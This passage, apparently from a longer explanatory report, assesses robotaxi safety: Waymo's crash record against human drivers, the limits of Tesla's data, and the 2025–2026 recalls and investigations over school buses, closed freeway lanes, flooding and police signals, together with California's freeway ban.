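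Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of this distance, and its cars have also been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after a second car hit him. Waymo doesn't appear to have caused either death, but RAND's test counts deaths regardless of fault, as do Waymo's statistics. With two deaths, the required distance rises to about 578 million miles.

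RAND's national figure is a poor match for Waymo, however. It counts deaths on all roads, while a fair comparison needs the number of vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets. The data from Teoh and colleagues give 4,895 of these in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have been in about six fatal crashes. The chance of two or fewer is

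$$e^{-6}\left(1 + 6 + \frac{6^2}{2}\right) \approx 6\%$$

This suggests that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but the result just misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. A third fatal crash would raise the chance to 15 per cent. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. That crash falls outside Waymo's published period and its five cities, but a similar crash within them could change the result by that much.

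Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone, so it would be a mistake to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95 per cent. If both fatal crashes are among Waymo's three serious ones, two-thirds of its serious crashes were fatal, compared with the roughly one in ten expected for human drivers. That could be chance, or it could be because the remaining crashes are mostly ones that other drivers cause at high speed.

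Other reasons to expect fewer deaths are that nobody drives Waymo's cars drunk or while texting, and that Waymo designed them to obey speed limits. The company also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results support the same conclusion, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they can't reveal kinds of fatal error that a human driver would not have made.

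### Why Tesla's figures say less

Tesla claims 3.11 million driverless miles by mid-October 2026, little more than 1 per cent of Waymo's total, and has filed 43 crash reports for its robotaxis. The resulting ratio of about 14 crashes per million miles is a poor measure of its crash rate, because the reports include crashes with a safety monitor on board, such as the early collisions under remote driving, while the mileage covers only cars without one. Many of the reports may also concern trivial contact. IIHS judged that only about a fifth of the crashes in its sample were serious enough for a person to report.

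Sorting the reports requires descriptions of what happened. Tesla long had its crash descriptions redacted as confidential business information, though details of some crashes have since come out. Waymo's reports usually describe each vehicle's movements, which has let outsiders work out who hit whom.

Tesla's cars have driven too few driverless miles to measure how often they have serious-injury crashes. At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers in Austin, about 0.5 such crashes would be expected in 3.11 million miles, so having none would be unremarkable. Crashes with any injury would be more informative, because people would have about ten over that distance, while cars as safe as Waymo's in Austin would have one or two. Tesla could already provide useful evidence by publishing, for each city, the injury crashes and miles of its cars without monitors.

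Tesla has far more data on Full Self-Driving in private cars, and its safety reports compare miles between collisions with averages for human drivers. But a person supervises every mile and corrects some of the software's errors. The figures therefore measure the software and the driver together, and can't show how safe either would be alone.

The comparison has other problems. Drivers choose when to turn the software on and may leave it off where they expect trouble. Teslas are also newer than the average American car. A fair comparison would need similar cars and drivers on the same roads, with the same definition of a collision. Even then, it would show only whether the software helps a supervising driver, not whether a robotaxi is safe.

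### From past miles to future safety

Waymo's record is much stronger evidence, but passengers and regulators want to know how its cars will perform next year. The argument from one to the other runs roughly as follows:

1. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than people, according to its reports and mileage.
2. Those reports and miles are complete and accurate.
3. Independent analysts have confirmed that the comparison is fair.
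4. Future software will drive at least as well as the software that produced the record.
5. Future roads and conditions will be similar enough to those in the record.
6. Waymo's cars will therefore continue to have far fewer injury crashes than people.

The second premise is well supported for injury crashes, because Waymo's sensors detect most collisions and NHTSA can punish a company that hides one. Even so, Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, failed in its legal duty to report fully how one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and NHTSA announced a consent order with the company in 2024. Mileage is less certain, because no federal rule requires companies to report it, and both Waymo and IIHS rely on Waymo's own count. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require monthly mileage by location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

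Outside analysis has improved but isn't fully independent. IIHS decided for itself which crashes to count and built its own human benchmark, but it used Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions, and two of its researchers had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. Collaborating is a reasonable way to agree on methods, but a mistake in the shared approach could affect both groups' results. Waymo also publishes data that let others repeat its calculations. In 2024 it thanked two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, for comments that led to some changes in a new release. The same release added four older crashes with injuries of unknown severity, which Waymo had previously left out.

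The premise about software is harder to establish, because the 271.3 million miles combine many versions. Earlier studies put the crash rate 64 per cent below the human one in 2017 and 55 per cent below it in 2024, so years of updates have not obviously made the cars worse. But one bad release would barely change a total this large. Suppose a new version had injury crashes at the human rate and drove 4 million miles before Waymo withdrew it. It would cause about 12 extra injury crashes, but the overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent. Analysts could easily notice the problem if they looked at that version separately, because it would have about 15 injury crashes instead of three. Waymo's public comparison does not divide the results by software version.

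Waymo is also changing the conditions it operates in. It opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August 2026 and has been preparing driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. It is testing its system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, and expanding onto more freeways, which its crash comparison excludes. San Diego may be similar enough to Los Angeles for the existing crash record to be a useful guide. The record is a much weaker guide to Denver, which gets regular snow, because the five cities in the data get little or none.

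## Failures, recalls and restrictions on the road

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they have also repeatedly passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes, even after the company changed their software to prevent these errors. Each of these failures tests an assumption behind the decision to release the cars. Such a decision may depend, for example, on the assumption that a car that detects deep water will stop before driving into it.

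### What a recall means for software

When a US vehicle manufacturer finds a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA and provide a remedy. For a faulty airbag, owners take their cars to a garage. Waymo owns its fleet and sends new software over the air, so it can finish the repair before it files the recall. Its school-bus recall of December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received the new software by 17 November.

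Even when a company has already made the repair, a recall requires it to describe the defect and the remedy in a public report. After an earlier Waymo recall, NHTSA reminded the company that it is illegal to sell a vehicle with a reported defect, or put it into commerce, before repairing it. If the problem continues, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate.

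A recall can cover many more vehicles than have malfunctioned. Waymo said all 3,067 of its vehicles had the school-bus defect because they ran the same software, but only a few of them ever passed a bus illegally. Digital Trends also points out that a completed update shows only that the company delivered a fix, which may not work. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 because Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, did too little to prevent misuse. NHTSA opened a recall query four months later, citing crashes in cars that already had the update.

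### School buses before and after the fix

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this change led cars to pass school buses:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses.
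3. Using the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car drove on to clear the way, although the bus was still signalling.

The feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release. The fault came from combining the feature with the new predictions, so engineers could have tested each part separately and missed it.

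Most of the fleet had the new software by mid-September. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. NHTSA began investigating on 17 October because of media reports about a Waymo car in Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

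By late November, the school district in Austin had documented 19 illegal passes. In one case, the student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children get on and off buses. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked the company whether it would agree. Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

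Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the November fix. The NTSB lists two cases in Austin in January 2026, one involving a bus on a special-needs route. In the other, a remote agent wrongly told the car that the bus was not signalling. The fix could not have prevented that error because it addressed a different problem, in which a car moved off to avoid blocking a bus.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency wrote that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. It will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.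 Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding, and that the total number of incidents isn't public.

Without that number, "a majority" is weak evidence about whether the fix helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period since then is much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the 30 school weeks that followed. Most incidents would have happened after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 0.8. The fleet was also growing, so the fall per mile would be larger. But a fix followed by 25 more incidents would be incomplete, and Waymo had used its confidence in the fix to justify driving during school hours.

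Waymo's figure of no citations since March is encouraging but hard to interpret. According to Education Week (2026), the company told a local news station in January that its cars met thousands of school buses a week. If that means 5,000, and schools were open for about 20 of the weeks since March, the cars met about 100,000 buses without a citation. By the rule $n \approx 3/p$, this would put the rate of cited passes below about one in 33,000. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody detects it. The bus in Austin on 12 January had cameras on its stop arms, and a violation involving a bus without them might go unrecorded.

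### Why injury rates hardly show this

Illegal passes can be frequent enough to alarm a school district and still have no visible effect on injury statistics. If a fleet makes $N$ illegal passes in a year, and each has a probability $q$ of injuring a child, the expected number of injuries is

$$H = N \times q$$

If the fleet made 100 passes a year, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an injury (both figures are invented), the expected number of injuries would be 0.1 a year, with about a 90 per cent chance of none. If a child were hurt, Waymo's total of injury crashes would rise from about 183 to 184, and its 82 per cent reduction would stay the same.

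Waymo's statement that the fault caused no collisions is also weak evidence that the passes were safe. With so few passes, collisions would be unlikely even if each pass were much more dangerous than ordinary driving.

### Closed freeway lanes

Injury statistics are even less informative about freeway driving, because Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways. In a city, a car that ends up somewhere it shouldn't be can often avoid danger by braking. With the same 0.2-second delay and braking as in the earlier example, a car needs about 11 metres to stop from 40 kilometres an hour and about 61 metres from 100. Remote help is also less useful at the higher speed, since the car travels almost 140 metres during a five-second wait for an answer.

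The events of 2026 concern whether the cars can recognise a closed lane. The spring entries come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and most of the autumn entries come from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which summarises Waymo's November filings.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Passed ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learn of closures |
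| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| June | | Waymo decided on a recall, updated all 3,871 cars and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed freeway lanes eight times | Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | Entered closed lanes three more times | Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November |
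| 11 November | | California barred driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |

In May, some cars entered freeway construction zones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and others because it failed to recognise the zones. According to SFist (2026), a passenger wrote that his car sped through cones and past construction trucks while police chased it. The June update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made the car slow down if it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave cars better information about planned closures and enabled remote agents to do more to help a car that had entered one.

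The autumn incidents are strong evidence that the update did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet was larger in the autumn, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Waymo doesn't publish its freeway miles for either period, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate per mile fell. The tighter limits of 6 November did not solve the problem either, since three more cars entered closed lanes three days later.

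Checking for obstacles doesn't help much when a row of cones closes a lane. The gap between two cones may be wide enough for a car, and the lane beyond may be empty for hundreds of metres. If the software doesn't recognise the closure, a validation layer that checks for collisions could approve a path through the gap.

### California's freeway ban

Two incidents in the Bay Area preceded the ban. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into roadworks on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*. The officers were carrying out a traffic break, holding back the vehicles behind them to keep the road ahead clear. The car briefly drove on the shoulder before the officers blocked that too, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo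 per 4.488 robotaxi*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless operations from the state's freeways, concluding that they were an "imminent hazard" to the public (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The restriction took effect on 11 November and covers Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo can still drive on other roads in the state and test on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel.

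The ban became public on 17 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere in the United States, although the ban applied only in California. It had been offering them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and its interim remedy is to keep the vehicles off freeways. Waymo does not appear to have announced a final remedy by the beginning of December 2026. California has set no date for lifting its freeway ban. According to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Waymo bị cấm chạy trên cao tốc*, Waymo must first show that its cars can detect and avoid construction zones and respond correctly to traffic police.

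Staying off freeways is much easier to verify than new software, but it makes trips slower, and the problem will still be there when Waymo returns to freeways.

### An officer behind passing traffic

Waymo's other November recall concerns a car that did not keep following a police officer's instruction to stop. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic at a junction signalled the car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

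A human driver knows that an officer's order to stop still applies when a truck hides the officer from view. Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain the order once the officer was out of sight. A test of gesture recognition could have missed this failure, because the car recognised the gesture correctly. The test would also have to hide the officer for several seconds and check that the car stayed where it was.

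Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. AutoSpies attributes the late recall filing partly to discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. Waymo says the crash is the only collision it has connected with the fault. It is too early to tell whether the update works, because the cars have used it for only a few weeks and rarely encounter an officer who disappears from view.

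### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a general fault that might cause a car to slow for such water on faster roads but not stop.

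The perception worked in this case, but the decision was wrong. Waymo didn't explain in its report why the software continued. Stopping on a fast road is risky, so avoiding it may usually be reasonable, but losing control in deep water can be far worse.

That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. In effect, this narrowed the operational design domain. The restriction removes much of the danger quickly, but it depends on predicting where water will collect, and a blocked drain can flood a street that no map marks as risky. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy, and NHTSA told the company that it still had to file a description of it.

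### When pulling over did harm

The car in San Antonio should have stopped and stayed there. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco did stop, but then caused serious harm by moving again to reach what its software treated as a safer place.

A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull the car over to the kerb, a manoeuvre meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 miles per hour before stopping again.

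Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, and it might have been the right choice after a minor side impact. But a fallback also relies on perception. The software had to locate the woman to choose the right manoeuvre, and it failed to do so. A remote driver might have seen more, but might also have moved the car without realising that someone was trapped.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the next month and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after certain crashes. It is unknown whether the change would have worked in regular service. California had already suspended Cruise's permits to deploy cars and to test them without a driver, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

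### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, during morning drop-off, a Waymo car struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries.

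The car was travelling at about 17 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour zone, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. Waymo said the car braked to less than 6 miles per hour before hitting the child. Waymo's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. An impact at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6. If the model is right, the software's quick reaction probably spared the child a much worse injury.

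Koopman's objection to NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver, applies here too, because the comparison begins only when the child comes into view. NHTSA is asking about the seconds before that, and whether the car was cautious enough for a street full of children at drop-off time. A small difference in speed could have mattered a lot. If the car took 0.2 seconds to start braking and then slowed by 7 metres per second every second, as in the earlier examples, the child was about 5.1 metres away when it reacted. From 15 miles per hour, it would have stopped in about 4.6 metres:

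$$6.7 \times 0.2 + \frac{6.7^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 4.6 \text{ m}$$

These assumptions may be wrong for the actual crash, but they show why driving under the speed limit doesn't settle the matter.

NHTSA is also examining the car's behaviour after the impact, and the National Transportation Safety Board has opened its own investigation. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

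The federal inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility is mainly about whether the software detects that its cameras are failing and warns the driver. A self-driving car should at least detect such a failure, and in a supervised Tesla, doing so also gives the driver a chance to take over in time.

NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. This is the step before NHTSA can seek a recall, according to Just Auto. The agency has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and is looking at six more that may be related.

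In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) adds that when the agency reviewed Tesla's responses, it found further crashes in which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A last-moment warning is nearly useless because a driver at 100 kilometres an hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 97 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in 3.5 seconds at that speed.

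Tesla introduced its system for detecting poor visibility when it began removing radar in 2021. Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported such crashes because of gaps in its data.

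In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, test results in fog, smoke and glare, and everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The letter doesn't describe the document's contents. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect, but its evidence weakens the argument that a supervising driver makes up for limited sensors, because drivers may not know that the software can no longer detect the road.

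### Why fixes may not last

In an interview in The Verge, cited in Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, Koopman links Waymo's trouble on freeways to its move towards end-to-end training. He thinks Waymo has struggled since then with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones. A network that learns from examples can fail when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. For example, a row of cones beside an open lane may look much like a row across a closed one.

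This is plausible, but public evidence can't establish it. Waymo opened freeway trips to passengers only in late 2025, so there is no record of its older software carrying passengers through the same closures. Waymo also hasn't specified in its recall reports whether each faulty behaviour came from trained networks or written rules. Hand-written software can also go wrong in situations its programmers didn't expect.

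The school-bus recall is better evidence of a related difficulty, which is that updating a learned system can introduce new errors. A change meant to improve predictions in general caused a new error at school buses by affecting a feature that had worked until then. Engineers can test for that error once they know about it, but the next update may affect some other feature, and they can't retest every combination of prediction and response. It is therefore safer to treat a fix for a learned system as a hypothesis that holds for the tested cases but has not yet been confirmed on the road.

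Engineers can make a fix more likely to work in new situations by testing for the cause of a failure as well as its circumstances. After the hand-signal crash, for instance, they could test the car with officers obscured by buses, vans and fog, and then with temporary stop signs obscured in the same ways. If the car improves only at detecting hidden officers, they have corrected just one symptom. They can also keep every past failure in a permanent set of tests that each release must pass. Neither method would guarantee that the car recognises a closure unlike any in the set.

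### Whether the recalls show that assurance works

Waymo's supporters can argue that the same events show the company acting responsibly. On this view, testing cannot find every fault before release, so a responsible company monitors its cars, restricts them when something goes wrong, and reports the defect. Waymo describes its November recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety, according to The Machine Record. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said of the school-bus recall that high standards include recognising when the cars' behaviour should be better.

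Human drivers pass school buses too, as five did in the Austin case of 12 January. When Waymo finds a fault in one car, it can update thousands within days, which is impossible with human drivers. It also recalled its cars over flooding after a single incident with nobody on board, so a company with no recalls might be looking less carefully for faults.

The flood case supports this reading well, because Waymo restricted its cars that day and decided on a recall four days later. The school-bus record supports it only partly. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case, but the fix took another eight weeks to reach every car, while a school district and a federal agency pressed the company. Waymo twice stopped freeway driving, made changes and resumed, and its cars entered closed lanes again. California then intervened before Waymo had stopped on its own.

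Monitoring should both find faults and check that they don't return. For the second task, the public has to rely on raw counts of citations and incidents rather than rates. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo favours further talks on how recalls should work for software that changes over time. A useful rule would require a company to report, for several months after each fix, how often its cars met the situation in question and how often they still handled it wrongly.
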